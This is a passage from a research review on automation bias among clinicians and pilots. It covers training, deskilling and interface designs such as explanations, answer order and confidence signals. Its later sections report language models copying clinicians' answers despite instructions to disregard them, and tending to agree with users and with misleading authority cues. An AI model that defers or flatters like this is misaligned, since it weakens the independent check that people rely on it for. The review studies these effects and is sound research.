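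Recording a first answer can also change what people do next. Küper's dermatologists adjusted a mark they had just made, while Hedman's participants diagnosed each image again from scratch in a second round. When the first answer was right and the advice agreed with it, the dermatologists switched to a wrong answer in 0.2% of cases and Hedman's participants in 9%. Advice that agreed with them can hardly have caused the 9%, which probably reflects the ordinary inconsistency of people who judge the same image twice. Some of the other changes in Hedman's study must have the same cause. This makes her participants look more open to advice than Küper's, and may partly explain why they corrected wrong answers much more often (about 50% against 10%).

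The choice of cases also affects which failure a study finds. A researcher interested in automation bias plants many errors in the advice, so most mistakes come from accepting wrong advice. An adviser that is usually right gives people many more chances to reject right advice. Choudhury's participants made more mistakes by accepting wrong advice (374 cases) than by rejecting right advice (112). At the same rates, with an adviser that was right 90% of the time, 1,000 recommendations would lead to about 50 cases of over-reliance and 148 of under-reliance, and the same people would seem too sceptical.

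Few studies measure enough to separate these explanations. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 measured trust, 41 of them mainly by asking people about it. The nurses' ratings show that a clinician can report less trust in wrong advice and still accept it.

For pilots, the difference may lie in what other information they have. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine may never have looked at their instrument readings, which were normal. A pilot who gets a collision advisory may also hear a controller or see another aircraft, and either is harder to ignore than a gauge. At Überlingen, the crew noticed evidence that contradicted the advisory, but that evidence was wrong.

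## Can training produce calibrated scepticism?

A course on AI might change a professional in three ways. It might give her *knowledge*, such as how often an adviser errs or what automation bias is. It might change her general *willingness* to accept advice. Or it might improve her *discrimination*, so that she rejects more wrong advice without rejecting more right advice.

A written test can measure knowledge. It is harder to tell whether training has made professionals better at distinguishing right advice from wrong or just more willing to reject advice, because either change leads them to accept wrong advice less often. To separate the two, researchers have to count how often people reject right advice and compare people who took the course with people who didn't, but they have rarely done both.

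### Teaching people about automation bias

In her experiment on whether a second person helps, Skitka also gave each of the 144 students one of three kinds of training on the automated aid. The aid again gave six wrong instructions during the flights.

| What the students learned | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They *could* check the aid against the gauges and map | 3.84 |
| They *must* check it | 3.31 |
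| They must check it, and people with such aids tend to make omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

Students who learned about the two errors made significantly fewer commission errors than either of the other groups. Telling students that they must check made no reliable difference by itself. Skitka also added the word "Verify" to every on-screen instruction for half of the students, but this made no reliable difference either.

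None of the interventions reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of 6. This may be because a wrong instruction at least prompts students to check the gauges. When the aid gives no instruction, they have to be watching the gauges already, and knowing about omission errors doesn't give them any more attention.

Even the best-taught students followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Skitka's results for this experiment cover only omission and commission errors, so they don't show whether these students got better at telling correct instructions from wrong ones. The lesson on the two errors prevented 1.25 commission errors per student. In a session like that of her other experiment, where the aid was right on 88 events, ignoring two more correct instructions would cancel that gain. Students probably didn't do so, since any who checked the gauges would have seen that the instructions were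 correct, but the published figures don't rule it out.

Accounts of this research differ on which errors the training reduced. Mosier and colleagues reported in a 1998 conference abstract that it reduced students' omission errors. Skitka's final report and the journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), instead report that commission errors fell and omission errors did not. The final report gives averages and statistical tests, so it is the better source. The abstract may describe an earlier analysis or contain a mistake.

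Mosier et al. (2001), in *Aircrews and automation bias*, gave airline crews training about automation bias and prompts to verify the automation's output, and found no effect of either. Pilots may have had less to learn. Those in the engine-fire experiment already knew that they should look for other signs of fire, but they shut down the engine anyway. Training is less likely to help pilots who make a mistake they already know about than students who don't know about it.

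In 2000, a year before the results from airline crews appeared, Skitka saw training that pointed out the likely errors as the most immediate remedy, according to Aviation Today. Parasuraman and Manzey later concluded in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Their conclusion also fits the student results, if "prevent" means eliminate.

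### Letting people see the adviser fail

A trainer can let people see an aid fail instead of telling them that it can. Manzey and his colleagues tested this with engineering students who supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. Before accepting a diagnosis, the students could check it by clicking on the relevant readings, each of which stayed visible for ten seconds.

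In the group's first experiment on this, students who saw the aid give false diagnoses during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that it could fail. But they didn't watch the system any more closely while the aid was silent.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then tested 23 students on the other kind of failure, in which the aid misses a fault. All of them were told that the aid could fail, and about half also saw it miss two of the ten faults during training. In the test afterwards, the aid missed two faults and later gave one false diagnosis.

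| | Saw missed alarms in training | Only heard that the aid could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 18% | 22% |
| Accepted the false diagnosis | about three quarters | about three quarters |

Experiencing missed alarms made students watch for them but did not make them question the aid's diagnoses. They learned to doubt one function of the aid rather than all of it, which is closer to calibrated than to blanket scepticism. But a course would then have to demonstrate each way an adviser can fail, and nobody knows all of them in advance.

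As the second row shows, the untrained students learned about as much from a single real failure as the others had from the training. The training was still worth having, because in an aircraft or a hospital the first failure may kill somebody.

A larger experiment suggests that what people learn from an aid's failure can last after their trust in it recovers. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) had 88 students work with the aid until it gave a false diagnosis at the end. Half of them had also seen it give one false diagnosis at the start. Two of these 44 accepted the final false diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. Whether the aid had given five or twenty correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference.

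Students who saw the aid fail early trusted it much less at first, but their trust slowly recovered as the aid got things right. Their checking didn't slip back in the same way. They looked at 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for students who had seen no early failure, and took no longer to do it. The students used the aid for only two hours, though, and an airline pilot or a radiologist would have to keep up the habit for years.

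Reichenbach and colleagues also looked at why 11 students accepted the false diagnosis:

- Six hadn't opened all the readings they needed.
- Four had opened them all but couldn't correctly recall what they showed. Three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been far too low.
- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway.

An instruction to check everything could have helped at most the first six. The four who looked without taking in what they saw resemble the pilots who remembered signs of fire that had never appeared, and it is hard to see how the instruction would have helped them.

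Neither experiment reports how often students rejected *correct* diagnoses. In this task, however, better checking should have helped students tell correct diagnoses from wrong ones, because anyone who opened the readings and understood them knew whether the aid was right. A radiologist who distrusts a mark on a mammogram, by contrast, can only look at the same image again. The Berlin results are therefore a better guide to cockpits, and to clinical tasks with a definite check, such as comparing a drafted dose with the patient's record, than to reading images.

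### Asking physicians to judge the AI case by case

*Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems* (Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu, 2024) reports a direct attempt in Japan to make physicians calibrate their trust. Twenty physicians read 20 written cases based on real patients. Each case came with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and half of the lists included the correct one. The physicians had three minutes to name up to three diagnoses of their own. Ten of the physicians also had to say, for every case, whether the correct diagnosis was on the AI's list.

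Physicians who had to answer this question diagnosed 41.5% of cases correctly, compared with 46% for the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, because with so few physicians the results are compatible with anything from a gain of about 4 percentage points to a loss of about 13.

The answers to the added question are more informative, because they measure discrimination almost directly.

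| | List included the diagnosis | List did not include it |
|---|---|---|
| Physician answered "yes" | 87 | 64 |
| Physician answered "no" | 13 | 36 |

The physicians could tell good lists from bad ones to some extent, but they mostly said yes. They score about 0.77 on the signal-detection measure used earlier, roughly half the invented "ordinary professional's" 1.39. They also estimated the AI's accuracy at 72.5% on average, compared with 45% in the group that had not answered the question. That difference was not statistically significant either, and it gives no evidence that thinking about the AI's reliability made physicians more sceptical.

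Physicians got the diagnosis right 54.5% of the time when they judged the list correctly and 20.8% of the time when they misjudged it. Sakamoto and colleagues suggest that more precise trust calibration might therefore improve diagnosis. But physicians may have judged the list correctly because they already knew the diagnosis. A physician who recognises a heart attack can see at once whether "heart attack" is on the list.

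The physicians received only a prompt, with no information about how accurate the AI was and no feedback on their judgements, so they had little to learn from. The prompt's question was also very general. Sakamoto and colleagues note that people seem to benefit more from specific questions, such as where the inconsistencies are. DEFT-AI's questions about the evidence for and against a conclusion are more specific in this way.

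### Medical training and AI training

If courses on AI do little, ordinary professional training may do more. Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, asked 21 clinicians to decide from written records whether children needed an autism evaluation. Each clinician read four cases, and in two of them software underlined possible signs of autism and suggested a diagnosis. Some clinicians had completed their medical training, others were still students or trainees, and none had any formal education in AI.

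| | Correct when the software was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Still in training | 11 of 16 | 0 of 4 |
| Training completed | 9 of 16 | 4 of 6 |

Leroy and colleagues think the trainees accepted the software's advice uncritically, while the experienced clinicians showed a productive scepticism that could sometimes go too far. The experienced clinicians' results could also have a simpler explanation, that they paid little attention to the software. They were right in 68% of cases without it and 59% with it, and they did no better when its advice was right than when it was wrong. If they did pay it little attention, they kept their independence but didn't distinguish good advice from bad.

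The evidence is too thin to support either reading with confidence. Only ten decisions involved wrong advice, and six of those concerned one child, whose record still contained, by mistake, a sentence saying he had autism. When clinicians read that record without the software, three of four trainees got it right, but neither of the two experienced clinicians did. The statistical test also treated each clinician's decisions as independent, which makes the difference between the groups look more certain than it is.

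Leroy and colleagues recommend AI literacy training for any hospital that introduces such software. Their experiment can't show whether the training would help, since no participant had received any.

The physicians in the Lahore trial had 20 hours of instruction, yet their reasoning scores were 14 points lower when the model's advice contained errors than when it was sound. Sánchez counts this among the evidence that relying on AI can do harm. The result shows that the instruction did not make physicians immune to wrong advice, but it doesn't show whether the instruction helped. If the gap would have been 28 points for untrained physicians, the course halved it. If it would have been 10, the course widened it, perhaps by making physicians more comfortable with the tool.

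### Keeping the skill that doubt depends on

A professional can catch an adviser's mistake only if she can still do enough of the task herself. The Berlin experiments offer weak evidence of how much this may matter. Among students who had never seen a false diagnosis before, about three quarters accepted one in Bahner's experiment, compared with a fifth in Reichenbach's. Reichenbach and colleagues had admitted only students who passed a test of diagnosing faults without the aid. The experiments differed in other ways too, so the test may not explain the gap.

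#### Endoscopists

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The AI marks possible growths on the screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Reiss reports in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors' tumor detection skills, study finds* that the centres then randomly assigned some colonoscopies to be done without AI. The researchers compared these with colonoscopies done before the AI was introduced.

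Before exposure to AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, when they worked without the AI, the rate was 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI Exposure May Reduce Polyp Detection Skills* reports that this fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex.

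The study followed 19 endoscopists and had no comparison group that never used AI. Anything else that changed at the four centres that winter, such as the mix of patients or the workload, could have contributed to the decline. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI who took no part in the study, told the UK's Science Media Centre that there were several reasons for caution about blaming AI alone, a comment also included in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The decline was also oddly fast. The data end in March 2022, so experienced doctors would have lost about a fifth of their detection rate within a few months. They may have kept the ability but, being used to AI's help, lost the habit of searching carefully without it.

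A larger Norwegian trial found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
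|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the only significant change was that the inexperienced doctors improved while they had the AI. They lost that gain afterwards but did not fall below where they had started.

This is reassuring but doesn't refute the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. Pedersen and colleagues also didn't count growths smaller than 5 millimetres. In a trial Sánchez describes, much of the AI's benefit came from small adenomas, so doctors could have become worse at spotting the smallest ones without the Norwegian figures showing it.

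The inexperienced doctors' adjusted detection rate hardly changed between the first and last phases of the trial, even though their colonoscopies in those phases were about 17 months apart on average. They may have already learned most of what they could learn from practice, or the AI may have kept finding growths that they would otherwise have learned to find, which would be a case of never-skilling. Telling these explanations apart would require a group of trainees who never used the AI, which the trial didn't have.

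Other evidence against deskilling comes from a study by Okumura and colleagues. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on the study, interprets the results as a sign that endoscopists learn from working with AI over time.

None of this research measured how often doctors catch the growths that the AI misses, which is what matters most for scepticism. While the AI is running, a decline in a doctor's own ability to spot growths does harm mainly when the AI misses one, because then only she can catch it. Her detection rate without AI is only a rough guide to how often she does.

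#### Pilots

Automation does not seem to erode all of pilots' skills equally. In a test that NASA researchers published in 2014, 16 working airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator. When they flew by hand, without the display that shows how to steer, they did nearly as well as with the autopilot on. During the arrival they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses, although just two of the 16 ever practised flying this way to maintain their skills.

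The pilots had more trouble with the cognitive tasks that the flight computer usually handles. When they navigated with older radio equipment, seven misplaced the point for abandoning the landing, and six then failed to fly the published heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the warnings that normally announce such failures.

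| | False altimeter | False heading indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Said that something was wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Checked the other instruments | 11 | 10 |
| Worked out the fault | 13 | 9 |
| Strayed from the assigned altitude or heading | 12 | 6 |

Nearly every pilot had the doubt that the competence view requires, but many didn't resolve it, even though other altimeters and heading indicators in the cockpit were working. All five pilots who didn't check the other altimeters went more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. Training these pilots to be more suspicious of their instruments would have taught them something they could already do.

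The experiment can't show that automation caused these weaknesses, because it tested each pilot only once and had no comparison group that flew simpler aircraft. But one result suggests a link. The researchers asked pilots every couple of minutes what they were thinking about, and those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Pilots may lose the skill when they stop following along while the computer navigates.

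#### Practice without the aid

Cao and colleagues recommend that hospitals have doctors practise regularly without the adviser, but there is little direct evidence that this works. The Polish endoscopists still did some of their colonoscopies without AI, and their detection rate fell in those same procedures. If the fall was real, occasional unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Planned sessions with feedback on what the doctor missed might do better, but neither the Polish nor the Norwegian researchers tried them.

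Seven of the 16 airline pilots said that they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training, but they handled the three instrument failures no better than the rest. The researchers suspect that airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures. That would fit what happened in Berlin, where students who had seen the aid miss alarms learned to watch for missed alarms but still accepted its false diagnosis.

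## Can interface design produce it?

Instead of training professionals, designers can change what accompanies the advice, when it appears and how it is worded. Most such measures are meant to reduce over-reliance and, as with training, the test is whether people still accept correct advice.

### Explanations

An explanation should help if bad advice tends to come with bad reasons. The professional reads the reasons, finds one that doesn't fit the case and rejects the advice.

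*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu et al., 2025), published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, reports two experiments that tested this. In one, 623 lay people judged whether moles in 12 photographs were harmless or melanomas. The AI was right on ten of the 12. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced it, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the same people's answers without AI.

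| What people saw | When the AI was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every kind of explanation made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether the answer was right or wrong, and the written explanation had the largest effect. There was no sign that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

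Greater acceptance still paid off, because the AI was usually right. People with written explanations gained 7.7 points overall, against 4.8 for those who saw only the prediction, though the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. At these rates, the written explanation does better than the bare prediction whenever the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. On average, people with AI were right 75.8% of the time, while following it every time would have scored 83.3%. So the people whom Xu and colleagues worry about for deferring too much would have scored higher by deferring more. (This counts a missed melanoma and a needless visit to the doctor as equally bad.)

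The written explanations were unlikely to expose the AI's mistakes, because the language model wrote them to support a prediction the AI had already made. When the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, the explanation cited the mole's asymmetry, a feature of many melanomas but also of some harmless moles. People trusted the written explanations even when dermatologists had rated them poor.

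#### Were physicians more resistant?

In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, with help from an AI that was right about 79% of the time. The accuracy of their first-choice diagnosis rose most, by 25.8 points, among those who saw only the AI's prediction, and least, by 17.7 points, among those who also saw a written explanation. This gap could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points in favour of the prediction alone to 4.4 points in favour of adding the explanation.

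Wrong advice hardly reduced the physicians' accuracy, whatever explanation came with it. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's advice against their training, whereas lay people may use the explanation to form an opinion.

Another possible explanation is that the physicians had very little accuracy to lose by following wrong advice. Without AI, their first choice was right on only 11.5% of the images. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would have scored the same as one who ignored the AI.

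The comparison with medical students has a similar problem. Xu and colleagues also tested 320 students and found more "deferential" participants among them, who gave right answers only where the AI was right. But a physician who is right 11.5% of the time and never looks at the AI would, about three times in four, miss all of the two or three images the AI labelled wrongly, and so count as deferential. Some students may have counted as deferential because they knew less dermatology.

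Written explanations did make physicians' confidence match their accuracy better. The correlation between the two was 0.49, against 0.08 without AI, and the benefit held even when the AI was wrong. This is promising because a physician who knows which of her answers are likely to be wrong can refer those patients to a dermatologist, even if she is no more accurate than before.

#### A list of diagnoses or a line of reasoning

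Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) got a better result from explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short history and at least one scan. Some radiologists worked without AI, and the rest had advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats.

| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Followed right diagnoses | Followed wrong diagnoses | Gain over no AI |
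|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | 5.0 points |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | 2.5 points |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | 12.2 points |

The ranges cover cases with sound explanations and cases with faulty ones. For the list of five, accuracy and following refer to the top diagnosis.

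Only the gain with step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists who saw the reasoning did better because they followed correct diagnoses more often and because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. They followed wrong diagnoses about as often as radiologists who saw almost no explanation, which doesn't fit Spitzer and colleagues' view that the reasoning helped radiologists find the model's mistakes.

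The researchers tried to remove that advantage in two ways. When they adjusted for whether the model was right, step-by-step reasoning still did best. When they kept only the cases where the three formats were all right or all wrong, it did not do significantly better than the others, but this restriction also excluded cases where the format could have mattered most.

The list of five did more obvious harm. When its top diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it at least twice as often as they followed wrong advice in the other formats. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so radiologists stop looking for other diagnoses.

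GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups. Radiologists shown step-by-step reasoning rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses, but the answers they typed instead could also be wrong. To finish behind the model, they must have found the right diagnosis in no more than about half of those cases.

#### The cost of checking

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants that may explain these mixed results. Explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than solving the problem alone. A written explanation that describes a mole's border saves a doctor no effort, because she has to examine the mole herself to check it.

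### Who answers first

A professional who sees the advice first may *anchor* on it, meaning she starts from the AI's answer and doesn't adjust it enough. The obvious remedy is to make her give her own answer before she sees the advice.

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one order or the other. They conclude that both lay people and physicians did worse when they saw wrong advice first, but their results only partly support this. Once participants had both judged the image and seen the advice, the order made no difference to their overall accuracy. The share who counted as deferential was higher when the AI's advice came first, by an average of 8.4 points among lay people, which was not statistically significant, and by 19 points among physicians given written explanations. For physicians, this measure is unreliable for the reason given above.

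Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents physicians' resistance to AI advice as weakest when they see the AI's diagnosis before making their own, and the researchers recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested both orders with 70 clinicians and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. In both, the system then summarised where the clinician and the model agreed and disagreed, and commented on each diagnosis.

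| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then clinician | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, and the trial was only big enough to detect a difference of about ten points or more. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, clinicians who saw the AI's advice first scored 8.9 points higher than those who answered first, a statistically significant difference. When clinicians answered first, seeing the advice afterwards raised their scores on these two parts in 52 cases and lowered them in 12.

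The trial doesn't show how clinicians handled right and wrong advice separately. With a model this accurate, anchoring on its answer would usually help. The result therefore doesn't contradict the concern about wrong advice, but it shows that making clinicians go first can have a drawback.

The dermatologists in Küper's study marked their own answer first and then kept 90% of their wrong answers when the AI was right. Spitzer and colleagues also cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis, but helped very little afterwards. Answering first may make doctors less likely to change their judgements, whether right or wrong.

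#### When the model anchors on the doctor

Everett's team also found that the model anchored on the clinician's answers. They compared the model's list of diagnoses with the clinician's in 58 cases. When the model answered first, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of cases. This rose to 48% when the model had already received the clinician's answers, despite instructions to disregard them.

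A second opinion that copies the first is of little use, because comparing the person's answer with the machine's no longer helps to reveal either one's errors. Designers can avoid this fairly easily by having the software run the model on the case alone and hold back its answer until the clinician has entered hers.

### Cognitive forcing

Having users answer before they see the advice is one kind of cognitive forcing. A designer can also make them wait for the advice, or wait before moving on to the next case. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces cognitive forcing to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt people who might otherwise act on a first impression.

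The best-known test with AI is a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, who found that forcing steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. But users disliked the forcing steps and tended to find the most effective ones the most frustrating.

Forcing steps give people time to think, but they don't supply evidence for checking the advice. A pilot who has to pause before acting on a fire message can read five other instruments, while a psychiatrist who has to pause over a prediction that a patient will become violent has no such instruments. *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people making decisions of that kind, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

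Forcing also takes up professionals' time. A radiologist who reads 100 scans a day and waits 30 seconds for each piece of advice loses 50 minutes. Suppose the advice is wrong on five scans and the delay helps her catch one more of those errors. That may be worth 50 minutes if the error is a missed cancer, but she spends most of that time waiting on the 95 scans where the advice is right. Zhang et al. add that people get no help from the AI while they decide independently, which removes part of the reason for having it.

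A forcing step that appears every time may also become routine. The word "Verify" on every instruction made no reliable difference to Skitka's student participants. Interrupting people only when the advice is doubtful would take less of their time and probably be more effective, but the software would have to detect doubtful advice.

### Confidence signals

A second trial from Lahore, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested a signal of this kind in 2026. The design was like the first trial's, except that the recommendations came from ChatGPT-5.1 and all 72 physicians could consult a set with errors planted in three of the six cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a percentage rating and a coloured light for each case.

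The ratings came from three language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Under the trial's registered plan, each model stated its confidence in the recommendation, and their average set the colour:

- **Red:** the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- **Orange:** it was above that level but below 100%.
- **Green:** all three models were 100% confident.

Physicians who saw the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That average combines cases with sound and flawed recommendations, so it can't show whether physicians got better at telling the two apart. Calibrated scepticism could have produced it, with scores about 15 points higher on the three flawed cases and unchanged on the sound ones. But a gain of 20 points on the flawed cases and a loss of 5 on the sound ones would give almost the same average,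 and would partly reflect blanket scepticism.

The planted errors probably made the signal look better than it would be in a clinic. ChatGPT had not made these mistakes, so three capable models had a good chance of detecting them. If GPT-5.1 makes a real mistake, the wrong answer was plausible enough for it to generate, and models trained on similar material may also accept it. The trial is therefore good evidence that physicians use a warning when they get one, but weaker evidence that the signal would warn them about real errors.

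#### When the model is confidently wrong

Zhang et al. write that displaying a model's confidence has repeatedly improved people's reliance on it, but only if the confidence is well calibrated, and models can be wrong with high confidence. Suppose an adviser is right on 900 of 1,000 cases, and the ordinary professional from the earlier table catches 40 of its 100 errors unaided. A signal then marks 60 of the errors as doubtful. She checks those closely and catches 48, but she checks the unmarked cases less carefully and catches only 4 of the 40 errors there.

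She now catches 52 errors in total, up from 40 without the signal. But she has become worse at catching the 40 confident errors, of which she would have caught about 16 without the signal. If the signal marked fewer than about 43 of the 100 errors, she would catch fewer in total than without it.

#### Past performance on similar cases

Instead of relying on the model's own confidence, a designer can show how often the model was right on similar past cases. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) compared five ways of describing an AI's performance in a study of 272 participants. Showing its performance on similar past cases improved decisions, especially when the AI was confident and wrong, but stating its overall accuracy did not. Participants made better decisions without reporting that they understood the system better.

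This suggests that the coloured lights did more than the general accuracy figure in the Lahore trial, which tested only the two together.

A local track record needs past cases with confirmed answers. If an AI was right on 18 of 20 similar cases, its true accuracy on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. For a rare disease there may be no similar cases, so the track record will be least informative where the AI is also likely to have had the least training data.

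### Support without recommendations

The measures so far all start with a recommendation and are meant to help people doubt it appropriately. Zhang et al. also tested a display that gave pilots no recommendation, only a table of nearby airports with possible problems marked in yellow or red. The table stayed on throughout the flight. In an emergency, the pilot selected what had happened and the markings changed. For instance, a 16-knot crosswind might not matter on a normal flight, but the table would mark it after an engine failure.

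The aim was to let pilots reason *forwards*, from the facts to a choice of airport. A recommendation encourages them to reason *backwards*, starting with an airport and looking for problems with it. On the flight with an engine failure, all eight pilots who saw only recommendations started from them. Six of the eight with the continuous display worked out their own options.

The display helped most in the medical emergency. Many pilots could use a plan they had already made for where to land if something urgent happened. The benefit was smaller after the engine failure, because pilots spent several minutes securing the engine and the aircraft had moved on by the time they chose an airport. Their plans were of little use when Hamburg airport closed, because they had prepared for an emergency that required landing quickly.

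After the engine failure, pilots with either recommendations or the continuous display decided faster, on average, than those with a plain table. The recommendations saved no more time than the continuous display did.

| Display | Time saved |
|---|---|
| Recommendations only | 85 seconds |
| Continuous display only | 99 seconds |
| Both | 119 seconds |

The evidence for the figure for recommendations alone is borderline. In the medical emergency, pilots with both were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though this evidence is also borderline. Zhang and colleagues think pilots who saw a recommendation for the first time had to stop and check it, whereas pilots who already had a plan could treat it as confirmation.

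The pilots with both kinds of support also overlooked the traffic at Hanover less often than those with recommendations alone, but the groups were too small to show that the continuous display was the reason.

#### Red markings as advice

Even without a recommendation, the AI influenced pilots by marking Berlin's wet runway in red. Pilots who saw the plain table mentioned the runway briefly or not at all. One pilot who saw the marking admitted looking at Hanover partly because red never looks good, even though the braking conditions in Berlin were fine.

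A red marking is in effect a small recommendation against an airport. Whoever sets the threshold decides what counts as a problem, and the pilot can't tell from the colour whether the runway is unusable or just damp. A display could show how serious each problem is, or an airline could set the thresholds with its pilots, but the study tested neither.

Pilots accepted the markings more readily than the recommendations, which 11 of the 32 rejected or found unhelpful. Thirty said the greatest benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the version without AI provided. Seventeen wanted to know exactly what the figures covered, such as whether the flying time included the approach. Only three asked why the system had recommended a particular airport, the question most AI explanations are meant to answer.

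One pilot compared good support to a captain who keeps his opinion to himself until the first officer has spoken. Some pilots wanted the system to show its recommendation only after they had made a decision, and Xu and colleagues favour the same order for doctors.

Designers have tried similar ideas in medicine. Zhang et al. describe a system that takes pathologists to the parts of a tissue image that might contain a tumour, without telling them how likely that is. Its makers accepted more false leads so that it would miss as little as possible. A pathologist who finds nothing in those areas can therefore be fairly sure that the rest is clear. Another proposal, for sepsis, would have the software suggest the laboratory tests that would most reduce uncertainty about the patient. A doctor who follows a poor suggestion orders an unnecessary test, which usually does less harm than a wrong diagnosis.

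### How a language model words its advice

A language model's wording is part of its interface. Xu told Columbia that an answer's fluency can hide its uncertainty, and that a good medical AI should sometimes tell people not to rely on what it has just written.

Expressing uncertainty can help people judge an AI's advice. In a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, people answered medical questions with an AI's help. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less and were more accurate. However, a model that hedges on everything produces blanket scepticism, and if it hedges only where it detects a difficulty, its unhedged mistakes become more persuasive.

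A friendly tone can also make over-reliance worse. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six factual questions using either a warm or a neutral chatbot. The chatbot was wrong on half of the questions, and participants could look up anything they liked. Those with the warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often, even though its friendliness gave them no new information.

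Being able to check did not solve the problem. Some participants always checked and others never did, and the choice depended mostly on existing attitudes, such as trust in chatbots, rather than on the particular answer. Yazan and colleagues also found that people who consulted another AI tended to be more accurate, while those who searched the web did not. The participants were members of the public answering trivia questions for ten pence each, so doctors might check more selectively.

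Developers have written rules about both problems. In its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to express uncertainty where it matters and not to flatter users or simply agree with them. In its constitution for the Claude models, Anthropic asks them to convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. These are aims, and researchers have to measure how far a model meets them.

Models' tendency to agree with users is hard to eliminate. RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes a 2026 study in which researchers added misleading cues to radiology questions. On questions without images, the models' average accuracy fell.

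| Cue in the question | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.8% |
| Anchoring on a particular answer | 80.4% |
| Needless complexity | 74.7% |
| Appeal to authority | 63.7% |

On questions with images, accuracy started at 59.5% and fell by as much as 44.9 points.

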